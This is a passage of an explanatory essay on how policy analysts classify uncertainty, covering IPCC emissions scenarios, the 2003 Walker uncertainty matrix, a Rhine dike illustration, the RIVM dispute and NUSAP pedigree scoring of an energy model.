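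The 5 percent figure assumes that the inputs are independent, but traffic may be heaviest on the evenings when most crews are out. If engines are always slow when four companies are busy, the chance of missing the target is 20 percent, even though the probabilities for each input are unchanged. More draws would not reveal the mistake, because they reduce only the error from random sampling. The analyst still has to know how the inputs move together. Percentages calculated from guessed distributions are also guesses. RAND's simulation of the Bronx, which also used random draws, gave useful answers because the team had five years of real alarm data.

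### Stories about the future

When analysts have no probability distribution to draw from, they can write scenarios, which are coherent descriptions of how the future might go, not forecasts. They usually begin by listing the external forces that could affect a policy and picking out those that are both important and hard to predict. Then they combine different values of these forces, drop the combinations that make no sense, and fill in the rest to make each story coherent. Finally, they turn each story into numbers for the model.

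In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published a famous set of scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Four storylines underlay the set. They differed in whether the world became more integrated or remained divided into regions, and in whether people gave priority to economic growth or to the environment. Each storyline had its own account of population, income and technology. Six teams of modellers turned the storylines into 40 numerical scenarios.

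Analysts test a policy by running it through every scenario. In the coastal town's table, the scenarios are the four futures for the sea. If the town will accept any benefit of at least €4 million, waiting is acceptable in two futures, the dike in three and the wall in all four. The wall is then a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures. But if the town insists on at least €6 million, the wall fails in all four futures and the dike passes in three. This test uses no probabilities, but its result depends on the minimum benefit the town chooses.

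One of Walker's three objections to the method is that experts choose which forces to include, and he thinks nobody is in a position to choose when the uncertainty is great. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on the tendency of planners "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Analysts who had left budget airlines out of their forecasts for the Channel Tunnel might well have left them out of their scenarios too. The criticism is fair, but it applies to any model, since somebody always decides what goes into it.

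He also objects that nobody knows what share of the possible futures the scenarios cover. Passing in three of the four scenarios does not mean the dike has a 75 percent chance of success, because the four may cover nearly everything that could happen or very little of it. RAND analysts later used computers to search thousands of futures. Their method fills the gaps between the scenarios but cannot add a force that nobody has listed.

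His remaining objection is that a wide range of results tempts politicians to do nothing. The scenarios are not entirely to blame, since a single forecast would make it easier to act only by hiding how little anyone knows.

### Odds for the emissions scenarios

The IPCC declined to say which of its 40 scenarios were more likely. Its 2001 assessment combined the scenarios with climate models and projected that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8 °C from 1990 to 2100, but gave no odds for any figure within that range.

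Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that governments need to know how likely a dangerous amount of warming is before they can decide what to do about it. A warming of 5.8 °C might call for a different response if it had an even chance than if it had one chance in a thousand. Without guidance on the odds, he argued, readers would assign their own.

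The obvious way to assign probabilities to the scenarios is to treat them all as equally likely, which brings back the trouble with the principle of insufficient reason. One of the four storylines, a world of rapid economic growth and close international ties, accounts for 17 of the 40 scenarios. That world has a probability of 42.5 percent if every scenario counts equally, but 25 percent if every storyline does. The difference reflects how many versions of each storyline the modellers happened to write. Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper nevertheless gave the scenarios equal weight in a 2001 article in *Science*, and calculated a 90 percent chance that warming without climate policies would be between 1.7 and 4.9 °C.

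Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the IPCC's scenarios, answered Schneider in *Nature* in July 2001. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, which are not possible for the twenty-first century. They added that each future depends on a long series of earlier developments, so analysts cannot freely combine assumptions about it. Low birth rates, for example, seldom go with high infant mortality. Grübler and Nakicenovic worried that Schneider's approach would replace honest uncertainty with spuriously precise expert opinion.

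Schneider was asking for degrees of belief, which can be given for events that never repeat, so the point about repetition does not settle the matter. The point about combinations is a reason to estimate the odds carefully, as in the example of the fire engines, rather than to withhold them. A better reason for refusing to give probabilities is that emissions depend on the decisions of governments, which were the intended readers. An official who reads that high emissions have a 10 percent probability is partly reading a forecast of his own behaviour. This reason is weaker for a coastal town, which has little influence on the world's emissions but still has to choose the height of its dike.

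Researchers went on using both approaches. Dessai and Hulme (2001), in *Climatic implications of revised IPCC emissions scenarios, the Kyoto Protocol*, combined Monte Carlo simulation with a preliminary version of the scenarios to estimate how the protocol, a 1997 emissions treaty, would affect the climate. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes other studies that used only a few separate cases. In one, Brian O'Neill and Michael Oppenheimer (2002) examined three levels at which the world might stabilise carbon dioxide and concluded that none would prevent widespread bleaching of coral reefs. Since this was true of all three, they did not need to know which was the most likely.

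### Names for ignorance

Both sides of this argument assumed that the scenarios described the possible futures fairly well. Other writers were asking what to call the uncertainty that remains when this assumption is in doubt.

In *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990), the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz offered one of the first schemes for classifying uncertainty. They classified uncertainties by source and by sort, and distinguished three sorts. The first, inexactness, is the spread around a number. If the town's engineers expect the sea to rise by 50 centimetres, give or take 10, the 10 centimetres express inexactness. The second, unreliability, concerns how far that spread should be trusted, and scientists usually express it as a level of confidence. A narrow spread can be unreliable. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff showed that physicists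 measuring constants such as the speed of light had often published error bars that were too narrow.

The last sort of uncertainty is the border with ignorance, at the limit of what the engineers know. They may suspect that ice sheets can break up in ways nobody has observed. Funtowicz and Ravetz held that no statistic can express this, and suggested giving each number a pedigree, a score for the quality of the process that produced it.

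Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, distinguished four kinds of uncertainty in a 1992 article in *Global Environmental Change*. Under risk, people know the odds. Under uncertainty, they know the main factors but not the odds. Under ignorance, they do not know what they do not know, which corresponds to total ignorance, not recognized ignorance, in the later scheme of Walker and colleagues. Under indeterminacy, the outcome is open because it depends on what people and institutions will do. For example, British scientists had judged the weedkiller 2,4,5-T safe if workers followed the instructions for its use. Farm workers replied that they often could not, such as when they lacked the proper equipment. The weedkiller's safety therefore depended partly on how farms were run, which laboratory tests of the chemical could not determine.

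Wynne read Funtowicz and Ravetz as arranging uncertainties on a scale from small to large, with ignorance at the far end. He disagreed, because he thought several kinds could be present at once, one beneath another. After the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in 1986, the British government told sheep farmers in the hills of north-west England that a ban on selling contaminated animals would last about three weeks. Government scientists had estimated how quickly radioactive caesium would disappear from the grass from its behaviour in clay soils, which trap it. But the hills have acid, peaty soils, where the grass kept taking it up, and some farms remained under restrictions until 2012. The officials had seen this as an ordinary forecast with a modest margin of error. They did not know that its assumption about the soil was wrong, and a grade for the forecast alone would not have recorded that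 ignorance.

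## The 2003 uncertainty matrix

In 2003, Walker and six co-authors proposed grading each part of an analysis separately, so that an assumption like the one about the sheep farmers' soil would get its own grade. They collected the grades in a table they called an uncertainty matrix.

The seven authors came from different disciplines, and each had been using a scheme that covered only some kinds of uncertainty. Six of them later explained in *Response to “To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined”* (Krayer von Krauss, Walker and colleagues, 2006) that analysts with a partial scheme often overlook the kinds it omits. Writers also used terms like "ignorance", "model uncertainty" and "natural variability" without saying how the terms were related. The authors therefore described every uncertainty in three ways: by its location (where in the analysis it sits), its nature (whether it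 comes from lack of knowledge or from variation in the thing itself) and its level (how much people can still say about it).

The location of uncertainty matters because analysts can study one part of a model carefully and go wrong in another. *Dealing With Uncertainty in Policy Analysis and Policymaking* (Walker and Marchau, 2003), which introduced the journal issue containing the paper, gives an example. In 1995 the Dutch parliament limited Schiphol, the country's main airport, to 44 million passengers a year, which was expected to be enough until at least 2015. The forecasters' model tied passenger numbers to national income because the two had risen closely together until then. Since nobody knew how income would grow, they ran three scenarios for it. By 1999 income had grown about as slowly as in the lowest scenario, but passenger numbers had grown faster than the forecast for the highest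 scenario.

The airline KLM had meanwhile made Schiphol a hub where passengers changed planes, and the share of transfer passengers rose from 27 percent in 1990 to 43 percent in 1998. An alliance with the American airline Northwest brought more transfer passengers, and the European Union opened air travel to competition, which lowered fares. The forecasters had explored the uncertainty in an input, national income, but the error was in the model's structure, so a fourth income scenario would not have helped.

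### The definition and the point of view

The paper defines uncertainty in two slightly different ways. The abstract defines it as any deviation from the ideal of "completely deterministic knowledge of the relevant system", which makes uncertainty a matter of what people know. The main text drops the word "knowledge" and defines it as any departure from complete determinism, which could also describe a world where some events are truly random. The difference seldom matters in practice, because the paper counts both lack of knowledge and natural variation as uncertainty. Someone about to toss a fair coin is uncertain under either definition. Both definitions are broad enough to include a rounding error and a complete surprise, so nearly all the useful information has to come from the location, nature and level.

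Walker and colleagues deliberately took the modeller's point of view, which covers the uncertainties that accumulate in a model's results and how robust the conclusions are to them. The policymaker's point of view also includes doubt about how to value the results when goals conflict. At Schiphol, the modeller would ask how many planes will land, and the policymaker would also ask how much quiet nights are worth compared with jobs. In the standard framework for policy analysis, the matrix covers the external forces (X), the system (R) and the outcomes (O), but not the weights given to those outcomes (W). Norton, Brown and Mysiak (2006), in *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?*, object that this may omit the most important sources of uncertainty.

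The choice keeps the task manageable, but it leaves the matrix without a row for disagreements over weights, such as the one between the traveller and her husband. Values enter only indirectly, through people's decisions about what to study.

### Location

In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in policy relevant sciences*, Krayer von Krauss (2006) explains the location of uncertainty with a world map drawn by a fifteenth-century European. The map would show Europe fairly well, and perhaps the parts of Asia that merchants visited, but America badly or not at all. Someone who knows this can identify the least reliable part of the map. Walker and colleagues list five locations in a model where uncertainty can occur.

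The context is the boundary of the study, which sets what the analysts include and which question they try to answer. One party may want to know all the environmental effects of a project, while another would accept a study of a few endangered species. Analysts who draw the boundary badly can make a Type III error, which is a precise answer to the wrong question. Walker and colleagues note that the public increasingly accuses experts of framing problems to suit the tools they already have. They recommend involving everyone with a stake from the beginning and carrying reasonable alternative framings through the analysis.

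Uncertainty about the model itself has two parts. Structural uncertainty means that several descriptions of the system are plausible, or that none of the available ones is adequate. Technical uncertainty comes from faults in the software or hardware, such as a typing error in the code. An early version of the Pentium processor gave wrong results in a broad range of calculations. Such faults are easy to overlook because the program usually still produces numbers.

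Decision makers control some inputs, such as a tax rate. Even when a policy is fully specified, its effect can be highly uncertain. This uncertainty is structural because it concerns how the system responds.

The uncertain parameters are those that analysts choose from experience or calibrate. Analysts can test a model on different data to find out whether it fits past data closely only because it has many adjustable parameters.

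Uncertainty in the model outcome combines the uncertainty from all the other locations in the matrix, so analysts have to assess those first. If the true value later becomes known, the prediction error is the difference between that value and the model's result. But most policy models describe situations that do not exist yet, so analysts cannot calculate this error when the decision is due.

The boundaries between these places are not always sharp. The Schiphol forecasters left out airline networks. Applying the definitions reasonably, one analyst could call this an error of context, because the networks lay outside the boundary of the study, and another could call it an error of structure, because the equation for passengers lacked a variable.

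### Nature

Krayer von Krauss uses the example of measuring average yearly rainfall to show why it matters whether uncertainty is epistemic or comes from variability. A researcher's gauge may be inaccurate, and she may misread it. These uncertainties are epistemic because she can reduce them with a better gauge and more care. Rainfall also differs from year to year, and this variability would remain even with a perfect gauge. Money for research may reduce the uncertainty if it comes mainly from lack of knowledge, but is unlikely to help if variability dominates. In that case, it may be better to choose a policy that people can adjust as they go.

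Walker and colleagues list four sources of variability. Natural processes can be random or chaotic. People behave inconsistently, for instance by saying one thing and doing another. Societies and economies change unpredictably. The last source is "technological surprise", which covers technological breakthroughs and the unexpected side-effects of technology.

Side-effects fit badly under variability. British farmers used to feed cattle with the remains of sheep and other animals, and in 1986 vets diagnosed the first cases of mad cow disease. In 1995 scientists discovered, to general surprise, that people could catch it too. Whether the disease could pass from cattle to people was a fixed fact that research could establish, and eventually did, so the uncertainty was epistemic by the paper's own definition. Classifying it as variability would have implied to ministers that research was unlikely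 to help. Breakthroughs fit better, since they depend partly on what inventors have yet to do. But nobody can describe a surprise in advance, and Krayer von Krauss's thesis defines variability as variation that people can describe but not reduce.

Walker and colleagues admit that it may be difficult to tell which uncertainty research can reduce, and that the distinction is often a matter of convenience and judgement. They still want analysts to make it, because it may be essential to the political debate. They suggest using a number's pedigree, the quality of the process that produced it, as a rough guide, since a number from a poor process may leave more room for improvement. The guide is only rough because research can also increase uncertainty.

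### Level

One end of the scale is determinism, which nobody reaches because every measurement differs from the true value. The sample may be unrepresentative (sampling error), the instrument may be consistently off (inaccuracy), or repeated readings may vary (imprecision).

Statistical uncertainty is any uncertainty that can be described adequately in statistical terms. It can occur anywhere in a model, including its structure, as long as the model's departures from the truth can be characterized statistically. A correct statistic can still be an inadequate description, as the traveller's 95 percent showed.

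Under scenario uncertainty, people can state a range of possible outcomes but do not understand the mechanisms well enough to give any outcome a probability. Walker and colleagues place the border with statistical uncertainty where a continuous range of outcomes with probabilities changes to separate possibilities without them, and analysts must choose which possibilities to study. Only the loss of probabilities is essential to this change. A die has separate outcomes with exact probabilities. Future sea level could fall anywhere in a continuous range, but nobody knows the probabilities. Krayer von Krauss's own diagram of scenario uncertainty includes a continuous range.

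His example is antibiotics in animal feed. From the 1940s, farmers added low doses to make animals grow faster. Scientists later feared that bacteria would become resistant and that the drugs would stop working in people. The evidence showed that resistance could develop, but not how quickly or how far, so scientists could describe the outcome without being able to estimate its probability.

Scenario uncertainty can exist even when nobody has written scenarios. Krayer von Krauss counts untested assumptions as a form of it, because each one is a choice among possibilities that the analysts have not compared. Walker and colleagues add that people may be unsure how large a development will be, or which developments matter. The Schiphol forecasters allowed for different rates of income growth but assumed that income was what mattered.

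Under recognized ignorance, people know neither how the parts of a system affect each other nor its statistical properties, and the scientific basis for writing scenarios is weak. Someone estimating the cost of mad cow disease in 1986 had no historical data and little idea how cattle caught it. The lost exports, the fall in demand at home and the public outcry all came later. Krayer von Krauss argues that there was no good reason even to think that anyone had listed all the kinds of cost.

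"Weak" is a matter of degree, so analysts can disagree about where scenario uncertainty ends. Krayer von Krauss's thesis gives a sharper test, which asks what people know about outcomes and probabilities:

| Level | Outcomes | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical uncertainty | Known | Known |
| Scenario uncertainty | Known | Unknown |
| Recognized ignorance | Unknown | Unknown |

The sharper test in the thesis is easier to remember, but it requires that people know all the possible outcomes for uncertainty to count as scenario uncertainty. Very few scenario writers would claim that, so taken literally, the test puts nearly every scenario study under recognized ignorance. The looser wording of 2003, "a range of possible outcomes", matches what analysts do. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues say that the definitions had to be broad enough for different disciplines to keep their own shades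 of meaning, and concede that this makes them hard to use consistently.

Walker and colleagues divide ignorance into reducible ignorance, which further research may resolve, and irreducible ignorance, where no research can provide enough knowledge of the essential relationships, for example because the system is chaotic. They also call irreducible ignorance "indeterminacy", a word Wynne had used for more ordinary cases, such as farm workers' use of weedkiller.

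The division is also hard to apply. The nature of an uncertainty is supposed to show whether research can help, so level and nature overlap here. And people who do not understand a mechanism are poorly placed to say that nobody ever will. They can say so confidently only when a theory explains the limit, as it does for some chaotic systems. In other cases, "not reducible soon" is about as much as the evidence supports.

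Total ignorance, at the far end of the scale, is when people do not know that they do not know. The paper's diagram ends in an arrow there because nobody can tell how far the ignorance extends. People can recognise total ignorance only in hindsight, as with the traveller's burst water main.

### How to fill in the table

The rows of the matrix are the locations of uncertainty in the model. Three columns are for its level (statistical uncertainty, scenario uncertainty and recognized ignorance), and two are for its nature (epistemic and variability). The analyst works row by row, listing the uncertainties at each location and marking the columns that apply.

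One item may need several marks, because it can involve more than one level and both natures. Walker and colleagues suggest giving each item an index number so that readers can find all its entries. They admit that it is not always clear how to divide an item among the columns, and that a detailed table can take considerable effort. Analysts should therefore decide how much detail a particular study needs.

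A mark in a column for deeper uncertainty does not make an item more important, so the analyst also needs a sensitivity analysis or a qualitative equivalent to find out which items matter. Krayer von Krauss retells a case from Funtowicz and Ravetz about firewood in the Himalayas. Estimates of how much each person burned differed by a factor of almost one hundred, but all the serious studies implied that deforestation was real and urgent, so the uncertainty hardly affected the decision to act.

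Analysts can use the table when planning a study, as a checklist during it, and in the final report. Walker and colleagues also want peer reviewers to fill it in again, because the original team may be overconfident or unaware of gaps in its model. Each table should be dated because grades change with time.

### An illustration: a river dike

Suppose engineers must decide how high to build a dike on a lower branch of the Rhine in the Netherlands. They need to know how much water the river may carry and how high the sea may rise, because a higher sea slows the river's outflow.

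For the river they have a record. The Dutch have measured its flow at Lobith, on the German border, since 1901, at first by timing sticks that floated on the surface. Measurements by that method were uncertain by about 10 percent, and later methods reduced this to about 5 percent. But Dutch safety standards extend to the 100,000-year flood, meaning a flow with one chance in 100,000 of occurring or being exceeded in any year. The chance that the 118 years from 1901 to 2018 include at least one such flood is

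1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^118 ≈ 0.0012,

or about one in 850. Engineers therefore fit a curve to the floods they have measured and extend it far beyond them.

Bomers, Schielen and Hulscher (2019), in *Decreasing uncertainty in flood frequency analyses by including historic flood events*, lengthened the record to about 700 years. They added estimates from old water levels and 12 floods before 1772 that other researchers had reconstructed from historical documents, and filled the missing years by drawing at random from the smaller floods in the later record. This reduced the uncertainty interval for the 100,000-year flood by 73 percent. The longer record also made the estimate steadier. If the record flood of 1926 had recurred in 2019, the estimate would have risen by 1,280 cubic metres per second with the short record but by only 180 with the long one.

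More data clearly reduced the statistical uncertainty, but the calculation assumes that the climate of past centuries is a fair guide and that one family of curves describes the largest floods. Bomers and colleagues acknowledge that using a single family neglects model uncertainty, and that combining several would widen the intervals. Several curves are plausible and nobody has observed enough extreme floods to choose between them, so this part of the item is closer to scenario uncertainty.

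For sea level, the engineers can use the climate scenarios that KNMI, the Dutch meteorological institute, published in 2023. If the world cuts its emissions quickly, the sea along the Dutch coast rises by 26 to 73 centimetres by 2100 from its 1995–2014 average. If emissions keep growing strongly until 2080, it rises by 59 to 124 centimetres. KNMI chose such different paths partly to show the consequences of international climate policy. Which path the world will follow is a scenario uncertainty as long as the engineers have no probabilities for the paths. The range within each path is at least partly statistical uncertainty.

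The high end of the range depends heavily on Antarctica. Xinhua's *Antarctica offers 30-50 year window to plan for sea level rise* (2026) describes a *Nature* study, led by Felicity McCormack of Monash University, which found that models that reproduce the present rate of ice loss can reliably project Antarctica's contribution to sea level for the next 30 to 50 years. Projections become less reliable later in the century, as rapid ice retreat becomes more likely. Lin (2026), in *Committed Antarctic Ice Sheet mass loss*, estimates that Antarctica could add as much as 25 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions. Lin adds that today's simulations leave out processes such as ice cracking and changes in the rivers and lakes beneath the ice sheet, any of which could alter the projections.

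That is recognized ignorance, though people still write scenarios for it. *New sea level scenarios for the Netherlands* presents unlikely but severe cases up to the year 2300, based on expert judgement, physical evidence and a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse. According to *What is the situation regarding the rising sea level*, from the Dutch flood-protection programme (the Delta Programme), the IPCC does not rule out a global rise of 2 metres by 2100, although the probability is currently low. An analyst who thinks the basis for these cases is good enough would move part of the ice-sheet entry from recognized ignorance to scenario uncertainty.

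The table below illustrates how the engineers might fill in the matrix and is not an official assessment. It covers only these three items, each in its own row with the location in brackets.

| Item (location) | Statistical uncertainty | Scenario uncertainty | Recognized ignorance | Epistemic | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Past flood flows (inputs, parameters) | Measurement errors; spread of yearly peaks | Which curve fits floods beyond the record | None entered | Short record; choice of curve | Weather from year to year |
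| 2. Sea level in 2100 (inputs) | Spread within one emissions path | Which path the world follows | None entered | Differences between models | What governments and companies decide |
| 3. Ice-sheet behaviour (inputs; structure of the ice models) | Loss over the next 30 to 50 years | Loss later in the century | Processes missing from the models | Most of it | Swings in weather and ocean currents |

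Uncertainty about the ice sheet has two locations in the matrix because the dike engineers treat the ice sheet's behaviour as an input, while the researchers who model the ice treat it as a question of model structure. Items 2 and 3 also overlap, since melting ice is part of sea-level rise, and the engineers must avoid counting it twice.

The grades depend on the question. If the engineers plan to rebuild the dike in 2065, most of item 3 falls under statistical uncertainty, because reliable projections reach that far. If the dike has to last until 2120, the deeper columns also apply. The items' importance also depends on the dike's location. At Lobith, far inland, the ice sheet would be just as poorly understood, but the sea hardly affects the river's height there, so the engineers could ignore the deepest entry in the table and focus on the flood curve.

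An entry in the matrix can also depend on when it is made. In October 2026 UC Irvine (2026) announced that a new model had doubled the estimated contribution of Thwaites Glacier, in West Antarctica, to sea-level rise by 2100, to as much as 30 millimetres. The researchers had accounted for a larger area beneath the ice that is coming into contact with warm ocean water. Engineers who had listed this among the missing processes in September would have had to change the entry in October. The decision about the dike might have stayed the same, since the extra 15 millimetres are small compared with the 98-centimetre range of KNMI's figures for 2100.

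### What the paper leaves loose

Total ignorance is on the scale but has no column in the table, which makes sense because an analyst who could write down an entry would no longer be totally ignorant of it. But Walker and colleagues also write that variability in the input data can fall into "all four levels", including total ignorance, and they describe the matrix as a way to make a complete inventory. Completeness is hard to judge because "None entered" under recognized ignorance for flood flows in the engineers' table could mean that they understand floods well or that they never thought to look for something missing. Peer reviewers may notice a gap the team overlooked, but they can't help with a hazard that nobody has imagined.

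Walker and colleagues also argue that their levels form "a complete logical structure". The levels are complete in the sense that any state of knowledge must lie somewhere between knowing everything and not knowing that anything is missing, but that doesn't mean every state fits one of the columns. The coastal town's engineers put the chance of a very fast rise between 10 and 40 percent, which is more than a list of outcomes but less than a probability. Cases where two experts give firm but different odds are also hard to place, because each expert would call the uncertainty statistical, but a person listening to both might not. Walker and colleagues allow readers to treat the columns as a continuum, which makes room for intermediate cases, but they give no rule for placing them.

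The authors argued in 2003 that systematic use of the matrix could substantially improve advice to policymakers. Their experience with models had informed the matrix, but they had not tried it on a real problem. They wrote that a sensible application was beyond the scope of the paper and that they intended to test the matrix in later research.

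## The matrix in use and its first critics, 2003 to 2008

In 2003 an agency within RIVM, the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment, adopted a modified version of the uncertainty matrix for its environmental reports. RIVM was still recovering from a public dispute over how it presented its numbers.

### The dispute at RIVM

Early in 1999 De Kwaadsteniet, a senior statistician at RIVM, accused the institute of "lies and deceit" in its reports on the state of the environment. He wrote in the newspaper *Trouw* that RIVM relied on the "virtual reality" of computer models that it had hardly checked against measurements. He also objected that it printed the results as single figures, with more digits than it could justify and no account of the uncertainty. The story stayed in the press and on television for several months and led to a debate in parliament, according to *Uncertainty,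 assumptions, and value commitments in the knowledge-base of complex environmental problems* (van der Sluijs, 2006).

The complaint about digits is easier to fix than the complaint about checking. If a model estimates a year's emissions at 152.3 kilotons and the true figure could be a fifth higher or lower, the institute can print "about 150, give or take 30". But if nobody has measured the emissions, the 30 also comes from the model or from someone's judgment, and printing it does not make the model any better.

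IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, had faced a similar charge before RIVM did. In 1984 Bill Keepin and Brian Wynne examined its world energy projections and called them "highly unstable and based on informal guesswork", and their criticism caused a crisis there too.

After the Dutch row, national and international reviewers audited the agency and recommended a project to settle how it should name, analyse and report uncertainty. The agency commissioned Utrecht University to write practical guidance. Van der Sluijs co-wrote both this guidance and the 2003 matrix paper, so his account of how well the agency learned from the row is not neutral.

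### The Dutch version of the matrix

The guidance ranged from a short checklist for small projects to a long manual and a catalogue of methods. The manual, by van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues (2003), in *RIVM/MNP Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication*, asks analysts to examine their own view of the problem before turning to any model. They describe the problem as they see it, list what they have left out, say who carries the burden of proof, and try to sum up their view in a slogan. Later they can answer the same questions as an opponent would.

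The manual's matrix keeps the three levels of the 2003 paper (statistical uncertainty, scenario uncertainty and recognized ignorance) and makes four changes:

- It adds rows for data and for expert judgement, and puts inputs and parameters under the heading of the model. An agency that also publishes measurements and experts' opinions needs somewhere to enter doubts about them.
- It adds a column for the strength of the knowledge base, which analysts grade as weak, fair or strong.
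- It adds a column for value-laden choices, graded small, medium or large. A choice is value-laden if it depends on the preferences of whoever makes it, such as which effects of a policy to study.
- Analysts enter a letter instead of a tick: A for crucial, B for important, C for medium importance, and nothing if the item hardly matters. A second table gives the reasons for each entry.

Walker and his co-authors had mentioned knowledge quality and values in passing but gave them no columns. The letters fill a bigger gap, because a tick under recognized ignorance in the original table looked the same whether or not the ignorance affected the decision. In the river dike example, engineers planning for 2120 might enter A for the missing ice-sheet processes, while engineers planning for 2065 might enter C.

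The letters are still judgements, and van der Sluijs and colleagues write that deciding which level an uncertainty belongs to is often subjective too. The table of reasons is therefore more useful than it looks, because a reader who disagrees with an entry can at least find out why it was made.

### Matching methods to grades

The catalogue of methods in *RIVM/MNP Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication* (van der Sluijs, Janssen and colleagues, 2004) links the cells of the matrix to tools. The table below simplifies three of its rows.

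| Location | Statistical uncertainty | Scenario uncertainty | Recognized ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, inputs and parameters | Sensitivity analysis, error formulas, Monte Carlo simulation, expert elicitation | Scenarios, expert elicitation | Scenarios, pedigree scores, quality checks, tests against data, expert elicitation |
| Model structure | Sensitivity analysis, several models, model checklist, expert elicitation | Scenarios, several models | Pedigree scores, model checklist, model comparison, tests against data |
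| Results | Scenarios, sensitivity analysis, error formulas, model comparison, expert elicitation | Scenarios, sensitivity analysis, expert elicitation | Pedigree scores, expert elicitation |

Error formulas are a quick substitute for Monte Carlo simulation. For example, if two independent quantities have standard errors of 3 and 4, their sum has a standard error of √(3² + 4²) = 5. In expert elicitation, analysts question experts using a fixed procedure and turn their judgements into numbers.

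The kind of tool changes toward the right of the table. Monte Carlo simulation gives the odds of a result, and scenarios give a set of possible results. Most of the tools under recognized ignorance help analysts examine how well founded a number is, and do not produce a result themselves.

Expert elicitation oddly appears in nearly every cell of the table. The manual defines scenario uncertainty as a condition in which nobody can specify even a degree of belief, but the catalogue says that elicitation usually produces degrees of belief. An analyst can avoid the contradiction by asking experts only for a range. The overlap also reflects the old quarrel between Schneider and the team that wrote the emissions scenarios, since an expert can put a number on almost anything and the table gives no rule for when to stop asking.

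Van der Sluijs and colleagues warn against reading the catalogue's table too strictly, and give an example that fits more than one column. An analyst with several plausible equations can add a switch to the model that selects one at random, with equal probability, in each Monte Carlo run. The output is a percentage, although the uncertainty is about the model's structure. Adding a slight variant of one equation would change the percentage, a weakness of every rule that assigns equal probabilities.

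### How to score where a number came from

Pedigree scores belong to a notation called NUSAP, which Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed in 1990 and which the catalogue explains in detail. The five letters stand for the five things that a writer should report about a quantity:

1. **Numeral**: the number itself.
2. **Unit**: what the number counts, with a date where it matters, as with money.
3. **Spread**: the range around the number, such as ±10 percent.
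4. **Assessment**: a judgement of how far to trust the number and its spread, which can be a significance level or a word like "optimistic".
5. **Pedigree**: a score for the process that produced the number.

According to the Wallaces, RAND first assumed a speed of 20 miles an hour for New York's fire engines. A sceptic could write this as 20, miles an hour, ±5, "optimistic", followed by a pedigree.

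Experts score the pedigree with a table that describes each score from 0 to 4. The criteria depend on the kind of number being assessed. The table below shows three of the five scores for parameters in an energy model.

| Criterion | Score 4 | Score 2 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy (is it the right quantity?) | Exact measure | Well correlated | Not clearly related |
| Empirical basis | Large sample of direct measurements | Modelled or derived data | Crude speculation |
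| Theory | Well established | Partial, with limited consensus | Crude speculation |
| Method | Best available practice | Acceptable, with limited consensus | No discernible rigour |
| Validation | Compared with independent measurements of the same thing | Compared with measurements that are not independent | None |

The strength of the number is the sum of its scores divided by the highest possible sum. For example, an expert might give the assumed speed 4 for proxy, because engine speed is exactly what the model needs, 1 for empirical basis, 2 for theory, 1 for method and 0 for validation, for a strength of 8/20 = 0.4. RAND later timed 2,000 responses, mostly by units in Lower Manhattan. The same expert might now give 4 for empirical basis and 3 for method, but only 2 for proxy, because Lower Manhattan is not the Bronx. The strength rises to 11/20 = 0.55, and the main doubt is now about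 where the measurements came from.

Spread and strength are independent, so a number can have a narrow spread and a poor pedigree, as physicists' published values for the speed of light once did. The catalogue also warns that a low score does not prove bad science. The score describes how much a field can know, and careful people may work in a field where little is known. Experts tend to score their own institute's numbers too high, so the catalogue recommends having trained facilitators run the scoring.

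### Thirty-nine numbers in an energy model

In June 2001, two years after the row, the method had its first trial on a large model, RIVM's TIMER model of world energy use. The IPCC had used TIMER for some of its emissions scenarios. In *Uncertainty management in complex models*, van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues (2002) examined one of those scenarios, B1, and assessed how good the numbers behind it were, not how likely it was.

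TIMER had 300 inputs, too many to discuss one by one, so the team first looked for those that affected projected carbon dioxide emissions most. They used a form of sensitivity analysis called the Morris method:

1. The computer picks a starting value at random for every input, within a set range, and runs the model.
2. It changes one input, runs the model again and records how far the result moved.
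3. It leaves that input at its new value and changes the next, until it has changed them all.
4. It repeats the whole process from other starting points.

One pass over 300 inputs takes 301 runs. Because each pass starts from a different point, the method can reveal that an input matters only when another input is high or low. An analysis that always returns to the best estimate would miss this. The team varied inputs from half to one and a half times their usual values. About a third of the inputs noticeably affected the result, and the effect of many depended on the values of others.

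The team listed 39 inputs, combining the most sensitive ones with some that one of TIMER's modellers considered doubtful. They invited 19 experts in energy and uncertainty to a two-day workshop in the Dutch town of Loosdrecht. The experts discussed the inputs in three groups, using printed cards, and then each wrote down their own scores.

Most of the 39 inputs had an average strength between 0.3 and 0.6, which means an average score between 1.2 and 2.4 out of 4. Validation scored consistently low, which is hardly surprising for numbers about the distant future. The team then plotted strength against sensitivity in what they called a diagnostic diagram. An input with a weak pedigree does little harm if the result barely depends on it, and the result can depend heavily on an input with a strong pedigree without anybody needing to worry much. Trouble comes from inputs that are weak and influential.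 Three were close to this "danger zone":

- **Structural change**, meaning shifts in what an economy produces. It strongly affects energy demand, but the model represented it in a highly idealised way with little theory or data behind it.
- **Population** in the B1 scenario, which had slightly better support.
- **Autonomous efficiency improvement**, the gain in energy efficiency that happens without any rise in prices. Experts disagreed about it, and put its strength anywhere from weak to moderate.

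This shows a research manager where to spend money. A Monte Carlo simulation over all 300 inputs would have done so less well, because most of its distributions would have been guesses. The scores are rough, however. Equal weights can hide a fatal flaw, because an input with scores of 4, 4, 2, 0 and 0 has the same strength as one with 2 throughout. The experts also agreed more within each group than between groups, which suggests that members of a group influenced each other. The team therefore published diagrams showing the lowest and highest scores on each criterion as well as the averages.

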